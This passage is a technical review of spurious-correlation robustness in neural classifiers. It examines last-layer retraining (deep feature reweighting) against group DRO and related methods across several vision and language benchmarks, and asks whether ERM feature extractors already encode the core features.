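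| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

DFR is within about a point and a half of group DRO on three datasets and trails it by three points on MultiNLI. It loses about four points of average accuracy on the image datasets and five on CivilComments. This is expected because large groups count more in the average, and the spurious feature helps in those groups.

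Unlike group DRO, DFR retrains only the last layer and needs no group labels for the training set. It could not have come this close to group DRO if all the useful information had to come from robustly training the extractor. So on these benchmarks, most of ERM's deficit on the worst group lies in the last layer.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because DFR fits parameters on the validation set, while group DRO uses it only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also compare DFR with Spread Spurious Attribute, which uses the labeled validation set to infer group labels for the training set and then trains the whole network. Spread Spurious Attribute's worst-group accuracies are 89.0 percent on Waterbirds, 89.8 on CelebA, 76.6 on MultiNLI and 69.9 on CivilComments. DFR is almost four points better on Waterbirds, slightly worse on CelebA and MultiNLI, and about the same on CivilComments.

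The deep feature reweighting paper describes the validation set as small, which fits Waterbirds, with about 1,200 images, better than MultiNLI, with 82,462 sentence pairs, 40 percent as many as its training set. The smallest MultiNLI group has 613 pairs, so each of the ten fits uses 6 × 613 = 3,678 pairs, but finding those 613 requires sorting through all the others. A search for negation words does this in MultiNLI, but a person usually has to sort photographs by eye.

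DFR needs minority examples to retrain the last layer, so it is limited when they are very scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tests DFR on small datasets whose validation sets contain the same extreme correlation as the training sets. Methods that build on explanations of the classifier's decisions generally did better there than DFR and group DRO. The most consistent of them adds altered copies of the images to the training set and needs no group labels. In the same study, replacing hand-made group labels with automatic ones, made by clustering heat maps of the image regions behind each decision, worked poorly when the features were complex or the imbalance was severe.

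DFR depends far less than group DRO on how the network was trained. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ERM networks on Waterbirds with eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1 to 76.5 percent before DFR and from 88.0 to 93.1 percent after it. The network that started lowest, trained with strong weight decay, reached 88.0 percent. Two networks can thus differ by 50 points on the worst group while their extractors encode the birds about equally well, so an ERM network's worst-group accuracy is a bad measure of what its extractor has learned.

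### How much of the network to retrain

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a new last layer works well only because any retraining on balanced data would. They reset and retrained progressively more of the network on the balanced validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Layers retrained from scratch | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1 | 88.3 |
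| Last two layers | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Last residual block | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| All layers | 35.6 | 77.8 |

Retraining the whole network from scratch is much worse than DFR, particularly on Waterbirds, where the balanced set is tiny. Much of the damage comes from resetting all the layers, which discards what the network learned from ImageNet. In a separate test, the whole network was fine-tuned from ImageNet weights for ten epochs on the balanced validation set, without using the training set. This reached 89.3 percent on Waterbirds and 84.4 percent on CelebA, about four points below DFR on each.

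So a network can learn the task fairly well from balanced data alone if it starts from good features. The 35.6 percent result shows that a few hundred images are too few for a deep network to learn good visual features from scratch, not that changing the extractor is harmful in itself. DFR uses both datasets by training the extractor on the large unbalanced one and the last layer on the small balanced one.

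### Precursors

Researchers studying class imbalance had already separated training the feature extractor from training the last layer. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) used a version of ImageNet whose classes range from 1,280 images down to 5. They trained a network normally, froze the extractor and refitted the last layer while sampling each class equally often. Accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 44.4 to 49.5 percent. Fine-tuning the extractor together with the last layer gave only 46.3 percent, or 48.8 percent with a lower learning rate.

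They also found that, after ordinary training, the last layer's weight vectors were longer for classes with more images, so common classes tended to get higher scores. Shrinking the long vectors, without any retraining, gave 49.4 percent accuracy. The feature extractors that worked best were trained with ordinary sampling, which suggests that imbalance hurts the last layer more than the features.

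These methods don't transfer directly to spurious correlations. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer with class-balanced sampling, worst-group accuracy was 74.5 percent on Waterbirds, no better than ERM, and 52.9 percent on CelebA. Class balancing equalizes the numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, but almost every waterbird still appears on water, so the background remains as good a predictor as before.

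Drawing each group equally often from CelebA's validation set gave a worst-group accuracy of 67.7 percent, against 88.3 percent for DFR on the same data. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference to DFR's subsampling. But the equal-sampling version also lacked DFR's L1 penalty and its averaging over ten fits, so subsampling may not explain the whole gap.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, came closest to DFR. They asked whether the bias of a large network is in its extractor or its classification layer. When they plotted the extractor's outputs in two dimensions, the groups formed reasonably separate clusters. They proposed two corrections that leave the extractor unchanged. One refits the last layer on data with fewer examples from the larger groups, and the other keeps the last layer but uses a different decision threshold for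 each value of the spurious attribute. Both were competitive with methods that change how the whole network trains.

Separate thresholds are an even smaller change than DFR, but they require knowing the spurious attribute of every new image, such as whether a bird is on land. DFR needs that information only when refitting the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues say their work differs from this earlier work mainly in using held-out data for the refit and in testing language datasets and large ImageNet models.

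Around the same time as DFR, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion about domain generalization, where a network trains on several kinds of data and has to work on a new kind. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the training domains, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier on its features using data from both the training and test domains. They call this "cheating", since the real task doesn't allow test-domain data, and use it to measure how well a linear classifier could do with those features.

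The cheating classifier beat the best existing methods by 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to a network trained with cheating in every layer, though it was about 5 points behind on a few domains. The same linear classifier did much worse on the pretrained features without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on other domains had made the difference. This comparison matters because a linear classifier can fit almost anything given enough entries, and its success would then be little evidence about the features. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) also separates the data for the classifier from the data for the rest of the network.

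### Skin lesions and mixed entries

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) independently tested DFR in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*. On Waterbirds, they nearly reproduced the original result, with accuracy on waterbirds on land rising from 72.9 to 92.6 percent. They then applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions, where nearly half of the benign lesions have a colored patch next to them and none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group of malignant lesions with patches, they pasted patches onto some malignant images in the validation and test sets.

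| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The worst group gained more than 21 points, and much of that gain probably came from rebalancing the classes. The ERM network missed about a third of the malignant lesions whether or not they had a patch, so the patch can't explain those errors. A likelier cause is that benign images outnumber malignant ones by more than seven to one in training. After DFR, accuracy rose on both malignant groups and fell on both benign ones, as would happen if the classifier simply predicted "malignant" more often.

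Le and colleagues also looked at which entries DFR kept. On average, 65 percent of the new last-layer weights were zero on Waterbirds and 96 percent on the skin images, so the new classifier uses only about 700 of the 2,048 entries on Waterbirds and 80 on the skin images. Activation maps show where in an image an entry is active. In these maps, some discarded entries were active only at the patch or the edges of the image, and some retained entries only at the lesion.

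Other retained entries were active at the lesion in images without a patch, but at the patch instead in images with one.

A linear layer can sometimes separate the signals in a mixed entry. If one entry equals lesion plus patch and another equals patch alone, subtracting the second from the first leaves the lesion. But this works only if the lesion's signal survives when a patch is present, and in these entries it seems to disappear. No choice of last-layer weights can recover it from them, though other entries may still carry it. Le and colleagues conclude that DFR improves accuracy without removing all reliance on the patch. They show only a few examples from one dataset and caution that the maps may be inaccurate, so their results are better evidence that such entries exist than that they affect many predictions.

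### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet models

The benchmarks have few classes and, in Waterbirds, an artificial correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues also applied DFR to a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, which relies on backgrounds even though nobody built that correlation into the data. They used ImageNet-9, a subset with nine broad classes and 45,000 training images. Its Mixed-Rand version pairs each object with a random background.

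The nine classes are new to the network, so even the baseline needed a new last layer, fitted to the original images. The baseline classified 92 percent of objects correctly against a black background but only 86 percent in Mixed-Rand. Evidently, the extractor could recognize some objects that were misclassified when they had misleading backgrounds. Fitting the last layer to Mixed-Rand images instead of the originals improved accuracy on objects with random backgrounds, no background, or paintings as backgrounds.

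DFR modestly reduced reliance on the background. On Mixed-Rand images, the baseline named the background's class instead of the object's 14.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.2 percent for DFR. When each object appeared on seven different backgrounds, the prediction stayed the same in 87.5 percent of cases for the baseline and 92.4 percent for DFR. A last layer fitted to a mixture of original and Mixed-Rand images did about as well (93.1 percent) and lost little accuracy on the original images, where the background is a legitimate clue.

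Textures proved harder to correct. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, whereas people tend to classify by shape. Researchers measure this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The shape bias is how often the network classifies these images by shape. Stylized ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet with the original textures removed by a style-transfer algorithm, so that only shape reliably indicates the class. The table gives the shape bias and the accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, in percent.

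| Network | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All layers trained on ImageNet | 21.4 | 76.0 |
| Same network, last layer refitted to stylized images | 34.0 | 65.1 |
| Same network, last layer refitted to both | 30.6 | 74.5 |
| All layers trained on stylized images | 81.4 | 60.3 |
| All layers trained on both | 34.7 | 74.6 |

When the training data include both stylized and unstylized images, refitting only the last layer raises shape bias about 70 percent as much as full training does, with nearly the same accuracy. When the data are all stylized, it raises shape bias only about a fifth as much, by 12.6 points compared with 60.

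The refit used 1.2 million stylized images, so lack of data can't explain the shortfall here, though it might on Waterbirds. The ImageNet extractor must encode some shape information, because a new last layer raised the shape bias. But a linear layer could not extract enough of it to outweigh texture when the two conflict. Reaching a shape bias of 81.4 percent required changing the extractor.

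## Whether robust training improves the features or only their weights

Deep feature reweighting can also show whether the gains of group DRO and upweighting come from the extractor or the last layer. If an ERM network and a group DRO network each get a new last layer, fitted by the same procedure on the same balanced data, any remaining difference between them must come from their extractors. Izmailov and colleagues built their study around this comparison.

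### The same refit for every method

They trained networks with ERM, class upweighting, group upweighting and group DRO, then applied DFR to each. They used default settings for ERM and upweighting but tuned group DRO's size adjustment C, weight decay and learning rate on worst-group validation accuracy, so the comparison favours group DRO.

They also added two datasets whose images look little like those in ImageNet. FMOW consists of satellite images sorted into 62 kinds of building or land use, and its groups are five world regions. CXR-14 consists of chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a collapsed lung. The spurious feature is the chest drain used as treatment, which most of the sick patients already have. The score for CXR-14 is the lower of two AUCs, one for sick patients with a drain and one for those without. Each AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient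 from that group above a random healthy one.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, or worst-group AUC for the X-rays. The last column shows the best refitted result among all the robust methods, with or without early stopping.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM, refitted | Group DRO, early-stopped | Group DRO, early-stopped and refitted | Best robust method, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 91.3 |
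| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| FMOW | 31.4 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| CXR-14 | 68.8 | 71.6 | – | – | 72.5 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 | 80.2 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO beats ERM by almost 22 points before refitting but trails it by about one point afterwards. The best robust method beats refitted ERM by no more than 1.7 points on any dataset, and that margin comes from picking the best of several methods after seeing the results.

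Refitting the last layer also does not improve the best group DRO networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The small changes are about what one would expect from noise, so group DRO had already found nearly the best last layer for its features. Refitting does help on FMOW, but for a reason unrelated to robustness. FMOW's validation and test images are newer than its training images, so a layer fitted to validation data also adapts to the later period.

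On CivilComments, refitting the last layer with DFR lowered the accuracy of early-stopped group DRO from 80.4 to 77.3 percent. The original last layer was also a linear classifier on the same features, so DFR evidently missed a better set of weights. Refitted accuracy is therefore a lower bound on what an extractor makes possible. A gap of two or three points between two extractors could be an artefact of the refit, but a gap of 20 points is too large to be one.

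### Early stopping and weight decay

These results help explain why DFR works on ERM networks trained with almost no regularization, even though Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO fails without strong regularization. The next table compares networks trained to the last epoch with networks taken from the epoch that had the best worst-group validation accuracy.

| Dataset and method | Last epoch | Last epoch, refitted | Early-stopped | Early-stopped, refitted |
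|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, upweighting by group | 67.7 | 91.3 | 77.4 | 90.7 |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 68.5 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| CelebA, upweighting by group | 49.1 | 85.4 | 83.7 | 89.8 |
| CelebA, group DRO | 66.3 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| CivilComments, group DRO | 70.6 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

Early stopping adds 10 to 35 points before refitting the last layer, but changes the result by only −3 to 4 points afterward. So most of the loss from training too long occurs in the last layer, and the extractor still carries the core feature. Upweighting on CelebA is a partial exception, since 4.4 points of the loss remain after refitting.

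ERM extractors are even less sensitive. On every dataset, they reached nearly the best refitted accuracy within five epochs, and further training did not reduce that accuracy, even where it made the original network less accurate.

It is less clear why the last layer deteriorates. One possible explanation was neural collapse, in which the feature vectors of all training images in a class converge on the class average late in training. Majority images dominate that average, so a last layer fitted to collapsed features would be biased towards them. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* tested this on the four benchmarks and found no sign of collapse within the usual number of epochs.

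Weight decay follows the same pattern as early stopping. Izmailov and colleagues trained ResNet-50s by ERM with weight decay from 0 to 0.01. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting, about five points below the best setting, and the highest afterwards. Training without weight decay was also competitive on Waterbirds and the X-rays. FMOW was the only dataset where some weight decay seemed to help the network learn better features.

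The two findings are therefore compatible. Group DRO needs regularization to keep its loss weights from losing their effect, but DFR avoids this problem because it replaces the last layer. On these benchmarks, strong regularization mostly changes how much weight the features get and has little effect on which features the network learns.

This evidence has a gap, because a weight decay of 0.01 is not very strong. Sagawa and colleagues used penalties 10 to 100 times as large. The search over group DRO settings included those values, and refitted ERM came within two points of whichever setting performed best. But the image experiments that isolate weight decay tested only much weaker penalties.

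In text models, where a wider range of weight decay has been tested, strong weight decay does damage the features. Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with weight decay from 0 to 100, though they used a different optimizer, so these values aren't directly comparable to the penalties above. Worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer was 73.8 percent with no weight decay and 74.6 percent at 1, then fell to 66.0 at 3 and 39.9 at 10. They also fitted a linear classifier to detect the negation words, which are the proxy in this dataset. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 83.6 percent with no weight decay to 94.4 at 3, so the network encoded the proxy better at that setting even though it encoded the core feature worse.

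### Data augmentation

Augmentation means altering the training images at random, for example by cropping or flipping them. Izmailov and colleagues compared five augmentation policies, including none. AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of an image, gave the best refitted accuracy on all four image datasets. Training without augmentation was competitive on every dataset except the X-rays.

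Some augmentations can damage the features. MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, lowered refitted accuracy on FMOW from 42 to 30 percent, perhaps because blended satellite images are too hard to read. Random Erasing, which greys out a rectangle of the image, lowered refitted accuracy on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a rectangle can hide the whole bird but seldom the whole background, so the network learns more about the background. Their evidence for this is thin, because the background was decodable with 91.8 percent worst-group accuracy after Random Erasing and 91.4 percent without augmentation, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

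### Architecture and pretraining

The choice of base model matters much more than the training method. Izmailov and colleagues used ERM to train 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 on each of FMOW and the X-ray dataset. On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer rose roughly linearly with average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set.

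Before refitting, average accuracy was a much weaker predictor of worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, many networks had a worst-group accuracy of about 20 percent regardless of their average accuracy. On CelebA, the network with the highest worst-group accuracy, a ResNet-101 at 51 percent, had a lower average accuracy (95.5 percent) than a large ConvNext, a more recent convolutional network (96.2 percent). Average accuracy is thus useful for judging a feature extractor but poor for judging how the last layer uses its features. This makes sense for Waterbirds, where a network must use some information about the birds to beat the 95 percent average accuracy of a classifier that uses only the background.

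The best extractors were ConvNext networks pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet. After ERM training and a refit, they reached 97.2 percent on Waterbirds, 92.2 on CelebA and 50.6 on FMOW. The Waterbirds figure is six points above the best robust training result with a ResNet-50. Earlier work had described vision transformers as especially robust to spurious correlations, but Izmailov and colleagues found no qualitative difference between them and convolutional networks of similar average accuracy.

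The same trend appears in language models on MultiNLI. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier trained to detect negation words.

| Model | Average | Worst group | Worst group, refitted | Negation decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, random starting weights | 59.1 | 26.0 | 45.4 | 94.9 |
| BERT-Base, pretrained | 82.3 | 66.1 | 73.8 | 83.6 |
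| BERT-Large, pretrained | 84.6 | 70.6 | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| DeBERTa-Base, pretrained | 88.9 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 80.2 |
| DeBERTa-Large, pretrained | 90.2 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 68.3 |

Replacing BERT-Base with DeBERTa-Large, a newer language model, adds 11 points after the refit, while robust training of BERT-Base adds less than one. Pretraining adds 28 points. Without it, the network learns to detect negation very well but the relation between the sentences badly.

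Pretraining matters on images too. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive on Waterbirds or FMOW, though the gap was much smaller on CelebA. Pretraining with labels worked best, and pretraining without labels came close. Some pretrained extractors do well on Waterbirds without any training on it, so part of what a refit measures there may come from pretraining rather than the training method.

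The X-ray results don't fit the pattern. Refitting often failed to improve the networks, and refitted AUC didn't track the average. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the original last layers may already have weighted the features correctly. However, the dataset has no healthy patients with a chest drain, so they could not build a balanced retraining set and fitted the new layer to all the validation data, where every patient with a drain is sick. Refitting on such data doesn't penalize the last layer for using the drain, so it is a weak test of whether the extractor encodes the disease itself.

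### Equal accuracy with different features

Refitted accuracy measures how well a linear classifier can predict the label when the spurious feature doesn't help. Two extractors can have the same refitted accuracy and still differ in how strongly they encode the spurious feature.

Suppose one extractor outputs 0.5b and g, and another outputs 0.5b and 0.1g, where b is the bird and g is the background, as before. If the two classes are equally common, a linear classifier that starts at zero and takes one gradient step has weights proportional to the average of the label times each entry. On balanced data these averages are 0.5 and 0 for both extractors, so the score is proportional to 0.25b and both classifiers label every image correctly. If the background matches the bird in 95 percent of images, the averages are 0.5 and 0.9 for the first extractor and 0.5 and 0.09 for the second. The first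 classifier's score is then proportional to 0.25b + 0.9g, so its prediction follows the background. The second's is proportional to 0.25b + 0.009g, so its prediction follows the bird.

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, ran a test of this kind on CelebA. They froze ResNet-18 extractors and fitted one new last layer to balanced validation data, another to the ordinary, biased training data, and a third to predict gender. They also trained extractors with an added penalty,

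λ × (1/C) Σ ‖μ(c, man) − μ(c, woman)‖² / d,

where μ is the average feature vector of a group, the sum runs over the C hair classes c, and d is the number of entries. The penalty pulls the averages for men and women with the same hair colour together, and it needs a gender label for every training image.

| Extractor | Worst group, new layer on balanced data | Worst group, new layer on biased data | Accuracy in predicting gender |
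|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.3 | 40.0 | 93.2 |
| Group DRO | 81.3 | 40.7 | 92.5 |
| ERM with penalty | 81.3 | 44.6 | 80.0 |
| Group DRO with penalty | 84.4 | 64.1 | 72.2 |

The four extractors are hard to tell apart in the balanced column, since the standard deviations between runs range from about 2 to 6 points. The last extractor clearly differs from the others in the other two columns, so equal refitted accuracy doesn't imply equal features.

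For ERM and group DRO without the penalty, though, all three columns agree. The group DRO network scored 86.3 percent with its own last layer and 40.7 percent with a new one fitted to biased data, almost exactly the same as ERM. This is stronger evidence than the refit alone that group DRO changes the extractor little, at least on CelebA. The 86.3 percent is also five points above the balanced refit, so here too a refit understates the score the features allow.

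The penalty gives limited protection. When Deng and colleagues trained every layer of the penalized group DRO network for another 30 epochs by ERM on the biased data, its worst-group accuracy fell from 88.0 to 44.4 percent. Without the penalty, it fell from 86.3 to 42.6 percent. The penalty also removed information unrelated to gender. In one pair of networks, a linear classifier for whether the person's mouth is open lost 13 points.

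### Claims of better features

Izmailov and colleagues left open whether any training method can improve substantially on ERM's features for a given base model. Several later methods act directly on the embeddings (the extractor's output vectors), and their papers report higher worst-group accuracy. These gains are evidence of better features only if the methods also outperform an ERM network whose last layer has been retrained.

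Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, don't make that comparison, although they cite the finding that ERM learns the core feature as their starting point. They penalize the matrix of embeddings in two ways, one that favours fewer independent directions and one that keeps correlated features from dropping out. Added to ERM, the penalties raised worst-group accuracy from 70.0 to 79.8 percent on Waterbirds and from 45.0 to 52.6 percent on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues got 91.1 and 89.4 percent by refitting the last layer of an ERM network. Wen and colleagues also got 78.9 percent on Waterbirds with ordinary weight decay on the last layer, so nearly all of that gain was possible without penalizing the embeddings. Their best results, 90.4 percent on Waterbirds and 91.4 percent on CelebA, came from combining the penalties with methods that use group labels in training,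 and are about level with a refit.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (SCER) has a better case for improving the features. Its method computes the average difference between the embeddings of different backgrounds within a class, and between those of different classes on the same background. It then adds a loss that discourages the last layer's weights from lining up with the background difference and encourages them to line up with the class difference. The paper compares SCER with Izmailov and colleagues' early-stopped group DRO results under the same settings but leaves out their refitted ERM results, which the table below adds.

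| Dataset | ERM, refitted | Group DRO, early-stopped | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.1 | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| CelebA | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
| MultiNLI | 72.6 | 73.5 | 77.9 |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 78.8 | 80.4 | 82.9 |

SCER's lead over refitted ERM is negligible on Waterbirds and 2.5 points on CelebA, but 5.3 on MultiNLI and 4.1 on CivilComments. Under the paper's main protocol, which includes refitted ERM only in the appendix, the results are similar, with near ties on the two image datasets and larger gaps on text. These gaps could reflect better features, but they could also reflect a better last layer, since SCER's loss acts on that layer's weights and uses group labels for the whole training set, while DFR fits its layer to the validation set alone. Refitting the last layer on SCER's own extractor would distinguish the two, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

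Deng and colleagues refit both networks, with and without their penalty. On UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars in which the background and a nearby object are both spurious features, the penalty raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by 26 points, from 56.7 to 82.7 percent. After refitting, the gain was 5.8 points, from 78.1 to 83.9. The gain after refitting was 0.1 points on Waterbirds and 4.1 on CelebA with a ResNet-50, but the CelebA accuracy reached only 85.4 percent, below the 88 to 89 percent that other researchers get by refitting a plain ERM network. Of these results, UrbanCars is the best sign that a training method can improve the features somewhat, but even there most of the original gain was in the weights.

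Editing the embeddings of a trained network can lower worst-group accuracy. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) fitted a linear classifier to a frozen pretrained model's embeddings of UrbanCars images, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 38.7 percent. Three versions of the experiment first edited the embeddings to remove biases that a language model had described. Their worst-group accuracies were 3.2, 8.1 and 11.3 percent, and overall accuracy also fell.

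## When the core feature is learned, borrowed from pretraining or missing

Refitting the last layer shows that an extractor's output encodes the core feature, but not how the feature got there. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* states the usual assumption that ERM learns both the core and the spurious feature, then relies too heavily on the spurious one in the last layer. But the extractor may already have had the core feature from pretraining, or may encode it only in the loose sense that a large random network encodes a little of everything. On some data, the feature is missing.

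### Birds from ImageNet

To separate the effects of pretraining from those of training on the benchmarks, Kirichenko and colleagues trained extractors on Waterbirds and CelebA, starting from either ImageNet weights or random weights. They also tested an ImageNet extractor that had not been trained on either benchmark. They fitted a new last layer to each extractor using balanced validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

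| Extractor | Waterbirds, original last layer | Waterbirds, refitted | CelebA, original last layer | CelebA, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet weights, then trained on the benchmark | 74.9 | 92.9 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet weights only | – | 88.7 | – | 73.1 |
| Random weights, then trained on the benchmark | 6.9 | 53.9 | 39.8 | 85.0 |

Izmailov and colleagues got 88.2 percent for the ImageNet-only extractor on Waterbirds, so training on Waterbirds adds four or five points to what ImageNet pretraining provides. Without that pretraining, the same 4,795 images produce an extractor that does little better than guessing on the worst group after a refit. Before the refit, this network's average accuracy was 88.0 percent, below the 95.0 percent of a classifier that uses only the background, so it had not even learned the background well.

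With a larger pretrained network, training on Waterbirds adds almost nothing. A ConvNext pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 94 percent after a refit without seeing any Waterbirds training images, and 94.3 percent after training on them. ImageNet-22k includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of feature learning, particularly with large-scale pretraining. The same caution applies to the earlier tests with grey backgrounds, because those networks also started from ImageNet weights.

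CelebA gives nearly the opposite result. A randomly initialized extractor trained on its 162,770 images reaches 85.0 percent, three points below the pretrained one, while ImageNet features alone reach 73.1 percent. Most of the features the refit uses seem to come from CelebA itself. A stronger pretrained network narrows this gap too. A very large ConvNext reached 88.3 percent without any training on CelebA, about four points below the best extractor that did train on it.

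MultiNLI is the best evidence among the standard benchmarks that ERM can build the core feature. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer to pretrained BERT-Base before any training on MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 37.4 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing among the three labels. After ordinary training it was 73.8 percent. For DeBERTa-Large, it rose from 61.8 to 84.8 percent. Training also made the proxy easier to decode. Worst-group accuracy for detecting negation rose from 69.9 to 83.6 percent in BERT-Base. Pretraining was still necessary, as the earlier comparison with a randomly initialized BERT-Base showed.

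### Digits stacked on harder images

Kirichenko and colleagues trained models from random weights to rule out any effect of pretraining, and built their own images, called Dominoes, to control how hard the core feature was to learn. The top half of each image is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half is the core feature, and depending on the version of the dataset it shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The bottom half always determines the label, and the top half agrees with the label in 95, 99 or 100 percent of training images.

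They trained a small residual network for 500 epochs on each combination. They measured its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on test images with the top half blacked out. They also measured decoded accuracy, which is the worst-group accuracy of a logistic regression fitted to the extractor's output on group-balanced data.

At 95 and 99 percent correlation, decoded accuracy came close to that of a network trained and tested on images with no digit on top, so the networks had learned the core feature well, even when it was a car or truck. At 100 percent, worst-group accuracy with the original last layer fell to zero on all three versions, but decoded accuracy stayed high for the 7s and 9s and for the clothes, though not for the cars and trucks.

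This seems to strongly support the view that networks learn features they don't use, since the digit on top was enough to solve the training task perfectly. But decoded accuracy can also be high because the last layer reuses features learned for another purpose, and a control experiment in the appendix tests for this. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on the top halves, to tell 0 from 1, then refitted its last layer on complete images with labels that followed the bottom half. This network had learned nothing about clothes or vehicles, so any success had to come from reused features.

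| Bottom half | Accuracy of the 0-or-1 network after refitting | Dominoes network, 95% and 99% correlation | Dominoes network, 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5 | Higher | Higher (about 99) |
| Coat or dress | 92.1 | Higher | About the same |
| Car or truck | 61.4 | Higher | About the same |

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image, so detectors for the strokes of a 0 or a 1 also respond to whatever is in the bottom half. They respond differently to a coat and a dress, and a new last layer can use that difference. A network that learned only the proxy should therefore reach about 92 percent accuracy on clothes, so this accuracy is not evidence that the Dominoes network learned about clothes when trained at 100 percent correlation.

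Guessing between cars and trucks gives 50 percent accuracy, so a network that scores about the same as the control's 61.4 percent has hardly any usable information about them. Only the 7s and 9s show learning that the control can't explain, and they are also the bottom halves closest in difficulty to the proxy.

Kirichenko and colleagues draw roughly the same line, concluding that the core feature is decodable if the correlation is weaker than 100 percent or if the two features differ less starkly in complexity than digits and vehicles do. The control supports the first condition but weakens the second, because at perfect correlation the core feature in the clothing images was decodable even though it had not been learned.

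### Colored digits

A second synthetic dataset, ColorMNIST, has five colors and five classes of two digits each (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). Each class usually appears in its own color. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for five epochs at several strengths of correlation between class and color, then refitted its last layer on images with random colors. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

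| Share of training images in the usual color | Original last layer | Refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

The same network reached 94.5 percent accuracy when color and class were unrelated. At correlations up to 95 percent, refitting the last layer recovers nearly all of that, even though accuracy before the refit has more than halved. At 99.5 percent, the network misclassifies every image in its worst group, but refitting the last layer on its features still gives 80.4 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

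Raising the correlation from 99.5 to 100 percent lowers accuracy by only three points. At 99.5 percent, about 270 of some 54,000 training images break the correlation, and at 100 percent none do. If those exceptions were what made the network learn about shape, removing them should have lowered accuracy more. Some of the shape information at 100 percent probably comes from filters that were present at random initialization or were learned for detecting colored strokes. Refitting the last layer of a network whose training did not reward learning shape would settle this, but Kirichenko and colleagues report such a control only for Dominoes.

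### Training without the exceptions

They made the same point on the real benchmarks by training the extractor without the minority groups, then fitting the last layer to a group-balanced subset of the training data that included those groups. All the extractors started from pretrained weights.

| Dataset | No minority examples, original last layer | No minority examples, refitted | All examples, refitted on validation data |
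|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 21.7 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 66.0 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 8.4 | 66.5 | 70.1 |

Kirichenko and colleagues take these results to mean that ERM extracts the core features well enough even if it never sees a minority example. But on Waterbirds the results are weak evidence about ERM, because the 89.9 percent accuracy is only about one point above that of the ImageNet extractor, which had seen no Waterbirds images.

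On CelebA the gain over ImageNet features is 16 points, so the extractor did learn something about hair from CelebA. But the training set left out only blond men. It still contained both blond and non-blond women, whom the network could not tell apart by gender, so it had to use hair. CelebA is therefore a much easier test than a dataset where hair color and gender are perfectly correlated.

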